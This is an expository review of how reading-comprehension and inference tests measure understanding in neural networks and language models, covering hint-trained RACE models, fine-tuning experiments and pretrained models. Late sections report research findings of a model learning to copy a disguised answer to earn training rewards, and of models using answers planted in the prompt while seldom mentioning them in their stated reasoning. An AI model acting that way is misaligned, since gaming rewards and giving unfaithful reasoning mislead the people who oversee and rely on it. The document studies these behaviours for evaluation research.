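Their definition covers rules that work in stages, as arithmetic does. They imagine a simple reference learner that is given the order of the stages and the correct result of every stage in every training example. It memorizes each stage's result for each input. The training data are fair if this learner then gets everything right, which it will if the data include every possible input to every stage at least once.

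Their smallest example has eight sentences of logic. Each joins two truth values, true (T) or false (F), with the sign $\Rightarrow$ ("if ... then"), which gives false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. A sign before the right-hand value either reverses it ($\neg$) or leaves it unchanged ($\varepsilon$).

| | Sentence | Right side becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $T \Rightarrow \varepsilon F$ | F | False |
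| Training | $T \Rightarrow \neg F$ | T | True |
| Training | $F \Rightarrow \neg T$ | F | True |
| Training | $F \Rightarrow \varepsilon T$ | T | True |
| Test | $T \Rightarrow \neg T$ | F | False |
| Test | $T \Rightarrow \varepsilon T$ | T | True |
| Test | $F \Rightarrow \neg F$ | T | True |
| Test | $F \Rightarrow \varepsilon F$ | F | True |

The training sentences include all four combinations of values that $\Rightarrow$ can join, and both $\neg$ and $\varepsilon$ applied to each value. A learner that stores these results can use them to evaluate the test sentences, none of which appear in training. If $T \Rightarrow \varepsilon F$ were missing, the data would no longer be fair, because the other three training sentences are all true and a learner that always answered "true" would get them all right.

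The learner also needs the third column. If it received only the final results, it could ignore the last letter and answer "false" whenever a sentence begins with T and contains $\varepsilon$. This rule fits all four training sentences but gets two of the four test sentences wrong, which is no better than chance.

Hint training has the same defect. A model can work out the answer from the story or copy it from the end of the passage. Both rules give the same result on every training question, so the data do not determine which one to learn. Only working out the answer from the story helps on the original exam.

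The hinted passages still contain the whole exam text, so a learner that knew to disregard the hint could learn as much from them as from the exam text alone. But nothing in the data indicates that the learner should disregard the hint.

Ordinary RACE would not pass the strict test either. It supplies only final answers, and nobody can list the stages of understanding a story, let alone show that a training set covers them all. We can therefore never prove that a model that fails on RACE was tested fairly. But RACE contains many questions that a copying rule gets wrong, while the hint version contains none.

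Researchers can easily set an unfair test by accident. Geiger and colleagues found unfair tests in two earlier studies of logical reasoning. In one, the training data left out every example with a particular pair of quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), and the test consisted of exactly those examples.

### Networks that failed a fair test

A supporter of the 2019 conclusion can reply that standard networks of the period also failed when the training data were fair. Geiger and colleagues built a fair task from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" implies "No tall kid does not kick some large rock".

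All the sentences followed one template with four quantifiers, optional negation and 100 possible words for each of the other positions, which allows more than $10^{26}$ pairs. The networks trained on 500,000 pairs, the least varied selection that was still fair. In training, they also received the correct results for the phrases within each pair. The test had 10,000 new pairs. The scores in the table are averages over five runs. Guessing would score about 33%.

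| Network | Training pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| Tree-shaped network, each sentence separately | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Recurrent network | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Tree-shaped network, both sentences together | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| The same with a more powerful combining step | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The recurrent network learned its training pairs almost perfectly but got nearly half of the new pairs wrong. None of the four standard networks clearly beat the one that averages word vectors and so ignores word order. Only the two networks that Geiger and colleagues designed around the structure of the task did well.

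They blamed the architecture. Doubling the length of the word vectors made virtually no difference. Three of the standard networks compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, but the rule requires comparing the sentences phrase by phrase. The network with attention can match words across the sentences but cannot repeat the step for larger and larger phrases. The five reading-comprehension models have a similar limitation, since they reduce the passage to one vector before comparing it with the options.

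This evidence makes it more believable that the five designs had real limits, but it comes from a different experiment on a different task, so it does not fix the argument from the hint experiment. Stacked quantifiers are also a narrow part of language, and a model that cannot handle them might still follow a story about a flooded road.

Later results on the same test give a reason not to generalize about neural networks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, reported that BERT, a pretrained model, scored 88.5% on the test's hardest version, while a recurrent network that started from random weights scored 46.3%. The two models differ in both design and pretraining, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

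### A learner who knows no English

Premise 3 compares the models with a reader who understands, and for Parikh and colleagues that reader is a student. These students have spoken Chinese since early childhood, have studied English for some time, and know what buses, letters and grandmothers are. The models, by contrast, started with at most a table of word vectors.

A fairer comparison is with someone who knows no English. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a similar case, English speakers who have never learned Mandarin, as an example of knowledge that is truly missing. These speakers do not understand Mandarin sentences, but no one would infer that they could not have learned the language.

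Suppose an adult who cannot read English receives the hinted passages with their questions, options and marked answers. She would soon notice that the right option is always repeated at the end of the passage. On new hinted passages, she would get nearly everything right by comparing the shapes of the letters. On the original exam, no option is repeated at the end, so she would have to guess or pick the option with the most words in the passage. Guessing would score 25%, and word matching would score 32% if she did it as systematically as Lai and colleagues' program. The hint-trained models averaged 28%.

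Her results would be much the same as theirs. It would be correct to conclude from the exam that she does not understand English, but absurd to conclude that she can learn only patterns, since she already knows one language and could learn English from better lessons.

The comparison is limited because she might study the stories out of curiosity, whereas gradient descent changes a network only in ways that reduce the loss. There is also independent evidence that adults can learn languages, and in 2019 there was much less evidence that networks like these could. So her case shows that the argument's last step is invalid, but not whether its conclusion is true.

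Comparisons of people with other creatures or machines can also mislead by overestimating human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this bias, called "anthropofabulation". Parikh and colleagues risk it by assuming, mostly without testing, that students would get close to 100% on the easy versions.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) add in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that researchers should not confuse a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary. Understanding English is sufficient for the hint version, and people would naturally use it there, at least to read the first sentence. But it is not necessary, as the woman who knows no English shows, so the models' scores of 95 to 99% are not evidence for or against comprehension.

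### Training briefly on the failed test

If a failure can come from either the data or the network, an obvious test is to change the data and see whether the failure goes away. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) take a model that does well on its ordinary test but badly on a new, harder one, train it further on a small number of examples of the harder kind, and then repeat both tests.

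| After the extra training | Likely explanation | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The new score catches up and the old one holds | The original training data had a gap | Distracting phrases such as "and true is true" |
| Neither score changes | The model has a weakness that a little more data cannot fix | Spelling errors |
| The old score falls | The two sets of data conflict, perhaps because one contains a shortcut | Statements with numbers |

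The cases in the table come from natural language inference. For the distracting phrases, one network closed over 90% of the gap between its two scores after further training on 100 examples. That number is less than 0.03% of the size of its original training data, so the network almost certainly had the ability to cope with the phrases.

On the statements with numbers, 100 examples closed the gap completely, but Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn arithmetic from so few. They found that a program with three simple rules scored over 80%. In 35% of the examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and "neither" was the right answer for 95% of those.

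Liu and colleagues also tried the method on BiDAF, one of Parikh and colleagues' five designs, using SQuAD passages with a misleading sentence at the end. After training on 400 such examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%. They suspected that it had simply used the fixed position of the misleading sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that Liu and colleagues' analysis dealt mostly with inference and gave only limited insight into question answering.

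A model's score may therefore recover because the model has learned the new test instead of the skill. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) guarded against this by making the extra training examples differ from the test in controlled ways. They trained BERT on examples such as "more than 7 years" implying "more than 2 years", then tested it on numbers from a different range. BERT did notably badly, a failure the original method could have missed.

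Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested inferences with and without the word "not", which reverses their direction. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. One of their networks, a recurrent one with attention and GloVe vectors, got 86.6% of such inferences right without "not" and 39.4% with it, where guessing would score 50%. It was apparently ignoring the "not". Only 38 of its training examples had a negation in both sentences, so training gave it little reason to do otherwise.

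The researchers then continued training on negated sentences, using different nouns from those in the test. The network's score on the negated test sentences rose to 96.2%, so it had learned something about "not" that carried over to new nouns. In the hint experiments, Parikh and colleagues' models had chosen wrong options more often after the question named them as wrong, but the inference network's improvement suggests that recurrent networks with attention can learn to take account of "not". However, the network's score on ordinary inference fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. A version that started without GloVe vectors or earlier inference training failed the negated test, scoring 35.5%.

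Parikh and colleagues did not report any brief retraining, but their two experiments serve as a full-scale version of the same test. Hint training fixed the failure to use hints, and ordinary training gets the same architectures to about 43% on the exam, so neither failure shows the limit of what those architectures can learn.

It would still be worth training a hint-trained model further on a few hundred ordinary questions. If its score rose quickly toward 43%, that would suggest the model had already learned something useful about passages and was not using it. If the score stayed near 28%, it would be premature to draw the usual conclusion that the model is weak, because these designs may need thousands of ordinary questions. Even a full recovery would not settle whether the model understands what it reads, since ordinary training also teaches shortcuts.

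### Knowledge that a test does not bring out

A hint-trained model that recovered quickly would show what Firestone calls competence without performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. The distinction comes from linguistics, where it explains why people who know English well still sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of a long sentence.

Psychologists who study infants distinguish between what infants understand and how well they perform. Babies drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. They look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them.

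Firestone's closest parallel to the hint experiment comes from image recognition. Many networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant". In their training photographs, texture had been enough to identify the animal. Other researchers retrained networks on pictures in which texture no longer identified the animal. These networks then classified by shape, which Firestone says they had not used "until their environment invited it".

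This example is about what a network can learn, because retraining changed the network. The original may have had no hidden knowledge of shape. The same ambiguity applies to the hint-trained models, and a different test could not fully resolve it, since any test measures performance.

Researchers can look for hidden knowledge more directly by changing a network's internal values. Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. If some part of it stores the sum of the first two, that part should hold 3 when the network adds 1, 2 and 3, and 9 when it adds 4, 5 and 6. Copying its contents from the second calculation into the first should change the first answer from 6 to 12, because 9 + 3 = 12. If it does, the network uses the stored sum.

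In the study of negation, Geiger and colleagues made about 7 million such swaps in BERT. They looked for groups of sentence pairs in which every swap had the effect that a correct rule for "not" predicts. The largest group had 98 of the 2,678 pairs, which is far more than chance would produce but only partial evidence of a general rule. Parikh and colleagues examined their reading models' attention weights but did not alter the models' internal vectors, so it is unknown whether hint training left behind any unused knowledge.

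The distinction does not excuse every failure. A chimpanzee called Nim grew up among people who taught him sign language, but he never mastered its grammar. Chimpanzees' inability to form the sounds of speech cannot explain that failure. Firestone's machine example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine image networks did no better than chance, or barely better, at this task. The best network could not learn one of the problems from a million examples, though people learn it from six.

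Even that verdict was provisional. Firestone notes that Funke and colleagues later found a solution by inefficient brute force. Funke and colleagues concluded that such tasks may not require feedback connections, which earlier researchers had thought might be necessary.

### The models that ignored the answer

The hint-trained models' low exam scores hardly help to show whether the five designs could learn to read. The models would likely have failed the exam even if the designs could learn to read, because hint training did not require it. The other half of Parikh and colleagues' study, with models trained on the real exam, is better evidence against comprehension.

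Training on the real exam did reward reading, at least some of the time, and the easy versions then asked for less than the exam does. A model that reached 43% by understanding passages should be able to understand one more sentence that restates the question with its answer. Comprehension therefore predicts a clear improvement. But the average score barely rose on the version with this sentence at the end (P3). As a share of the questions that the models had been getting wrong, the net gain was

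$$\frac{43.24 - 42.57}{100 - 42.57} \approx 0.012$$

or about one wrong answer in 85. If the models had understood and used the sentence in just one in ten of those questions, the average would have gone up by 5.7 points.

This result also concerns the models people wanted to know about. Researchers presented scores on RACE as progress in reading comprehension, whereas nobody would expect a model trained on passages that state the answer to learn to read.

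A defender of these models could argue that the score reflects a failure of performance rather than a lack of understanding, since the models may have been able to understand the added sentence but lost it in the weighted sum. But when that sentence replaced the whole passage (P7), the models corrected a net of only about one in nine wrong answers. The defender could still object that the models had never trained on single-sentence passages.

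The training set includes about 13,900 questions that word matching is enough to answer, if their proportion is the same as in the sample that crowdworkers sorted. This weakens another defense of the models, that they never learned from the exam questions to take an answer straight from the text.

The O2 results also count against a weaker defence, that the models had learned to extract the gist of a passage and choose the option that suited it. This would explain why the hints did not help, since one added sentence would barely change the gist. But wrong options taken from unrelated questions should then have made the task easier for the models, and they did not.

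Only the objection about starting points remains. The results are good evidence that exam questions and a table of word vectors were not enough to teach the five designs to read, but they do not show how the designs would have done with more language to learn from.

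## What changes when a model has already learned language from large amounts of text

The networks in the 2019 experiments had to learn English and the exam at the same time. A pretrained network learns from general text first and trains on exam questions later, so researchers can use it to see how much of the 2019 result depended on starting with almost no English.

### What pretraining supplies

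BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in blanks. A program hides some of the words in a text, and training makes the hidden words more probable given the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $w_i$ the word at position $i$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log P(w_i \mid \text{the text with the words in } M \text{ hidden})$$

Training a model to fill in blanks does not require anyone to write questions or mark answers, so almost any text will do. In Mei's story, the blank might be "instead" in "he would leave at noon instead", a word that is likely only because an earlier plan has fallen through. Other blanks can be filled from the neighboring words alone, such as "water" after "the river road was under". But no single shortcut works for all the blanks, unlike in the hint version, where one works for every question.

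RoBERTa was pretrained on 160 GB of books, Wikipedia, news and web pages, according to *Accenture at CheckThat! 2020* (2020). That is roughly 27 billion words, compared with about 9 million in RACE's passages. The amount of text is only part of the difference, since BERT was trained on about half as much text (16 GB) as the GloVe vectors that Dhingra and colleagues used. GloVe supplies only word vectors, while pretraining adjusts every layer of the network. A pretrained network can therefore start on the exam with some grasp of how "not" changes a claim or whom "he" refers to.

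Pretraining could also change what happens when the training passages state the answer. The hint-trained networks probably learned to copy before they had any useful comprehension features, but a pretrained network starts with such features.

### RACE scores since 2019

To adapt its model to the RACE exam, *RoBERTa* (2019) joins the passage, the question and one answer option into a single text, and does this for each option. The network processes each text as a whole, and a small added layer turns the result into a score. Fine-tuning on RACE's training questions adjusts the network to give the right option the highest score.

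| Model | Fine-tuned on RACE for the test | Middle school | High school | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Attention Reader | Yes | – | – | 44.1% |
| BERT-large | Yes | 76.6% | 70.1% | 72.0% |
| XLNet-large | Yes | 85.4% | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 86.5% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | Yes | – | – | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 82.0% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 94.7% | 92.3% | 93.0% |

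XLNet and DeBERTa are pretrained networks similar to BERT. The DeBERTa score comes from *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022). The last two rows come from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 language models on the questions without giving them any solved examples. The overall scores in those two rows are averages weighted by the number of questions at each level.

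*RoBERTa* gives the model's high-school score as 81.3%, probably a misprint for 81.8%, the figure in *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (de Wynter and Perry, 2020). A score of 81.3% would make the average of the two levels 82.8%, but *RoBERTa* reports an average of 83.2%, which matches 81.8%.

Pretraining does not account for all of the jump from 44% to 72%. BERT and RoBERTa can compare each option's words directly with the passage and the question, while the five older designs first reduced the passage to one vector. Separating the effect of pretraining from that of design would require training a network of BERT's design on RACE from random starting values. *MPNet* (2020) isolates only the effect of more pretraining text. Its network scored 70.4% after pretraining on 16 GB and 76.1% after 160 GB, with most of the gain on the high-school questions.

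A pretrained model also doesn't need fine-tuning on RACE to do well on it. Khan and colleagues did not fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B, a small model by current standards, yet it beat BERT-large at both levels of the exam. It may have been trained on RACE earlier, though, since the exam has been public since 2017 and developers seldom disclose all their training data.

GPT-4o scored 92.3% on the high-school questions, which is a little suspicious. Berzak and colleagues put the highest meaningful score at 86.4%, because so many of the questions have no single right answer. Their estimate may be too low, or GPT-4o may be good at guessing what examiners had in mind. It may also have trained on the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some publicly available models, given a few questions from a test, reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the right answers.

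Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because language models also scored almost perfectly on *OKBench*'s questions about newly published news articles.

### Training on easy questions

If pretrained models bring real ability to a test, a little easy practice might be enough to bring it out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models that had trained on easy questions with models that had trained on hard ones. They tested both on hard questions and calculated

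$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{None}}{\text{Hard} - \text{None}}$$

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or neither. A model that scored 40% without training on either, 56% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones would have recovered 80% of the gap.

Their main results come from using in-context learning with Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved questions before the new one in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters.

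| Questions | Easy | Hard | Gap recovered | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 | 1,588 |
| MMLU (science, math and computing) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 | 603 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 | 427 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic stories) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 | 333 |

In one of the hard GSM8K problems, John hires a driver to take him to and from work, 30 miles each way, 5 days a week for 50 weeks. He pays $2 a mile plus a $150 monthly bonus. After examples with only two or three steps, Llama 2 worked out 250 days at $120 each, added $1,800 in bonuses and got the right total of $31,800.

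The 95% intervals in the table are wide, and the StrategyQA result is compatible with easy questions having no effect. The gain from training can also be small. On the full range of ARC questions, Llama 2 scored 85.9% with no examples and 91.8% with ten, so recovering the whole gain means improving by about 6 points. But on GSM8K, eight examples raised the score from 4.8% to 56.2%.

Ten examples are too few to teach a model college science, and Hase and colleagues conclude that easy questions bring out knowledge from pretraining. They also tested whether the examples merely show the model what an answer should look like, but trivially simple questions in the same format were not enough to explain the results. Examples could also be too easy. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, while third-grade examples recovered 57%.

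Later work has been less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how thousands of language models had done on them. Their formula, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$:

$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Researchers sorted each of six question sets into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models improved mostly on neighboring levels, and fine-tuning sometimes made them worse on distant ones.

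Kordi and colleagues regard this as a direct challenge to Hase and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Kordi and colleagues left out each model's score on the difficulty level it was trained on, so their results do not show how much training on hard questions would have helped on hard questions. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions, which may have brought out much of their ability before the study's own training began.

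The training method probably matters too. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's parameters over five passes through the data. Hase and colleagues either left the model unchanged or adjusted it much more lightly, typically with about twelve updates. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems improved performance on larger ones with every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used.

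### An easier question or a stated answer

The easy training material in Hase and colleagues' study has little in common with that in the hint experiment, where models scored close to chance on the real exam, so the two results don't conflict. A two-step arithmetic problem still requires arithmetic, so a model that learns to solve it practices part of what an eight-step problem needs. When a passage states its answer, a model can answer the question without reading the story. In terms of fair tests, the short problems give evidence for the right rule, while the hinted passages do not favor that rule over copying.

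Training with partial hints comes in between. *QuestA* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems, with part of each solution in the prompt. On tests without hints, the model averaged 63.3%, compared with 60.4% after the same training without hints and 53.1% before this training. With part of the solution given, the model has less to work out, so it may learn from problems that were otherwise too hard. In a similar experiment, *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) found that gradually withdrawing the hints during training led to a higher average (62.6%) than keeping them throughout (60.8%).

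*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to measure how much a solution owes to its hint. Take the correct solutions that a model writes with the hint, and compare how probable each one is with and without it. The average logarithm of that ratio is the hint reliance $\rho$. If $p_h$ is the model's success rate with the hint and $p$ its success rate without it, then

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho}$$

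Suppose a model solves 98% of problems with a hint. If its solutions are just as probable without the hint, $\rho$ is 0 and the model must solve at least 98% on its own. If they are typically four times as probable with the hint, the guarantee falls to 24.5%. If they just copy the hint, they are very improbable without it, and the guarantee is close to 0%.

Pretraining does not prevent a model from learning to copy. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) ran a close variant of the hint experiment on Qwen2.5-3B. They put the right answer at the front of math problems, disguised as a problem number, and trained the model with rewards for right answers. The model learned to copy the number and failed when the researchers removed it.

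So starting with useful features was not enough to prevent copying, at least in mathematics, where copying lets a model skip the many steps it may otherwise need to write out. Repeating the experiment on RACE with a model such as RoBERTa would be a closer comparison, because RoBERTa chooses an option without writing anything.

A stated answer can also do damage when it is shown only to the model writing the training solutions, not to the model being trained on them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 math problems, given either the problem alone or the problem, its answer and an instruction to reason toward that answer. They kept only correct solutions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each kind. On 500 competition problems, the copy trained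 on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model, while the copy trained on solutions written with the answer scored 78.9%.

Most of the drop in score came from the instruction. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the model scored 90.7% after training, compared with about 94% under more neutral instructions. The researchers found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. The drop was far milder than the collapse of the hint-trained networks, but the training problems contained no answer to copy.

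### Abilities that come back

When a pretrained model's score falls after fine-tuning, the model may still have the ability being tested. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) studied this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which could already solve about 95% of a set of competition math problems. Sheikh trained one copy on 579 of the model's own correct solutions, using each about eight times, and another for just as long on 4,480 different solutions, using each once. Both copies still scored about 95%.

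Sheikh then trained both copies on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. After twenty updates at a high learning rate, the copy that had trained on varied solutions still scored 94.7%, while the one that had repeated the same solutions scored 59.3%. The size of the losses varied widely in other training runs, but they were always in the same direction.

Whenever the weakened copy stopped early, Sheikh added the word "Wait" to make it continue, which closed only 41% of the gap in scores. By a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, this counted as evidence that the competence was gone. But a single training update on new worked solutions then raised the score to 84.7%, and five updates, using 160 examples in total, closed about 98% of the gap.

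The model might have been relearning mathematics from the new solutions, so Sheikh also tried training it on chat replies that showed how to reason before answering but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these replies worked just as well. The model had evidently kept its mathematical ability but stopped using it.

A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, at least if the model had it before. Even when reasonable attempts to bring out the ability fail, the model may still have it. A better test is whether the ability returns after much less training than the model would need to learn it, preferably training that does not teach that ability.

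Sheikh's result does not mean that the hint-trained networks of 2019 had a hidden ability to read. Those networks started from random parameters and never showed the ability that hint training might have suppressed. Sheikh's method also kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, so it never overwrote what the model had learned in pretraining.

The wording of a prompt can hide a model's ability. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 23.7% of RACE's high-school questions right, slightly below chance, when the prompt contained only the test item. When the prompt also gave the model an expert role and told it to think step by step, it scored 84.0%. The scoring program looked for the first letter that could be an answer, so the form of the replies may have caused many of the failures.

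### Current models with the answer in front of them

The 2019 models hardly benefited from a stated answer unless they had trained on such hints. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, both since superseded, on problems with a hint directly after the question. Some hints quoted a professor's answer, and others looked like confidential data left in the prompt by mistake.

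The paper gives accuracy as a percentage of the replies that followed the required format. The table instead shows the number of right answers out of all 100 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with the number of usable replies in brackets.

| Hint | GPT-4o | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 (97) | 50 (73) |
| Professor, right answer | 46 (96) | 67 (71) |
| Professor, right answer as a short calculation | 25 (98) | 55 (73) |
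| Confidential data, right answer | 68 (96) | 49 (53) |
| Professor, wrong answer | 17 (90) | 22 (35) |
| Confidential data, wrong answer | 9 (90) | 22 (36) |

GPT-4o clearly used the right answers, and its score quadrupled when they looked like confidential data. Gemini's results depend on whether unusable replies are counted. With the same hint, its accuracy on usable replies rose from 68% to 92%, but its number of right answers did not rise, because nearly half of its replies broke the format.

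Neither model copied every answer it was given. GPT-4o still missed 32 problems when given the right answer, and the professor's wrong answers did not lower its score. A student might also ignore a hint from a doubtful source, so it is hard to count these misses as failures of reading. Gemini was easier to mislead on another set of arithmetic problems, where wrong hints cut its accuracy from 68% to 45% of usable replies.

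On these problems, the models rarely mentioned a hint that stated the right answer. GPT-4o mentioned it in about 4% of its replies when the answer came from a professor and 3% when it looked confidential. Gemini never mentioned it in the first case and did so in about 6% of its replies in the second. Gemini mentioned hints more often when they gave the right answer as a short calculation (78% of the time) or stated a wrong answer (about a quarter of the time). A model's written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether it used a right answer stated in the prompt.

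### Questions that people find easy

Parikh and colleagues also expected a model with real comprehension to do better on middle-school questions than on high-school ones, but their five models did worse on the middle-school questions. Khan and colleagues tested 20 language models with four kinds of prompt, and every model did better on the middle-school questions with each kind. GPT-4o scored only 2.4 points higher on them, but its high-school score left little room for a larger gap. These results are again weak evidence of comprehension, because even simple word matching does better on the middle-school questions.

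Hase and colleagues found the same tendency in tasks other than reading comprehension. Llama 2's accuracy fell as questions got harder by nearly every human measure they tried, including grade level, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

For individual questions, the link is much weaker. Kordi and colleagues compared human measures of difficulty with their own ranking of how hard questions were for models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a harder set of problems. Most other measures had little or no positive correlation. This may be partly because some measures, such as the length of the answer, are crude signs of how hard a person would find a question.

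Even on Yang and colleagues' paired questions, where the hard one includes the easy one, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes solved only the hard one.

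## Whether current language models understand what they read

GPT-4o answers 93% of RACE questions correctly, but partial-input tests on earlier models showed that clues in the questions can account for a good deal of such a score. Another check is to damage the text and measure how far the score falls. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models this way, including one that reasons before it answers.

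### Sentences without their nouns

They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

Two sets of questions, MNLI and ANLI, differ in how people wrote them. For MNLI, crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis to fit each of three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Contradictions often contain "not", "no" or "never", so the hypothesis alone can reveal the label. A simple program that saw only the hypotheses scored 54.3%. For ANLI, annotators tried to write hypotheses that strong models would get wrong, which left fewer such cues. The same kind of program scored 42 to 43% on ANLI.

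An invented example shows how removing words affects a contradiction with and without a cue:

| What remains | Premise | Contradiction with a cue | Contradiction without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | The driver waited because the road had flooded. | The driver did not wait. | The driver left at once. |
| All but the nouns | The waited because the had flooded. | The did not wait. | The left at once. |
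| Only nouns and verbs | driver waited road had flooded | driver did wait | driver left |

Without the nouns, a reader can't tell who waited or what flooded, but "not" still suggests a contradiction. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes "not", so "driver did wait" seems to follow from the premise. The last column still contains a contradiction, because "left" conflicts with "waited".

The next table gives each system's accuracy on complete sentences and the share of its above-chance accuracy that it kept when the nouns were removed. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on inference questions, is included for comparison. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

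| System | MNLI, complete | MNLI, share kept | ANLI, complete | ANLI, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
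| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI and 14 to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference between the two OLMo models. Shuffling the words had a similar effect, and both OLMo models kept 52% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 2% on ANLI.

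Models also tend to repeat one answer when sentences are damaged. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI questions, compared with 52% for complete sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest, which raised the share the model kept from 22% by plain accuracy to 49%. They could not do this for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, which returned no label scores, so those two may have kept more than the table shows.

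Grok 4.7, the model that reasons before answering, kept nearly as large a share on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but by their figures Mistral Large 3 kept only 1.6 times as much. Grok answered only 400 questions per task, so its MNLI share has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. It may be a real exception, but one model is not enough to show that reasoning makes the difference.

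### Memory or cues

A model could answer damaged questions correctly because the originals were in its training data. The OLMo models' training text is public, so the researchers could check this directly. They searched an earlier version of the text for 13-word runs from the questions and found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round, but only 21% of those from MNLI, the set on which the models held up better. They then compared questions whose premises they had found with the rest. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and those differences were not all in the same direction.

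Cues explained the results better, at least for three of the open models. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on questions that the hypothesis-only program got right than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, these three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on those questions than on the others. But GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on them when the nouns were missing, so the MNLI results do not show that cues explain every model's performance.

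Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so that the models they tested could not answer from memory. Two other language models wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and the other avoiding the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the intended ones. This left 168 questions in MNLI's style and 148 without those cues. The other 52 questions paired earlier and later versions of sentences in Wikipedia articles.

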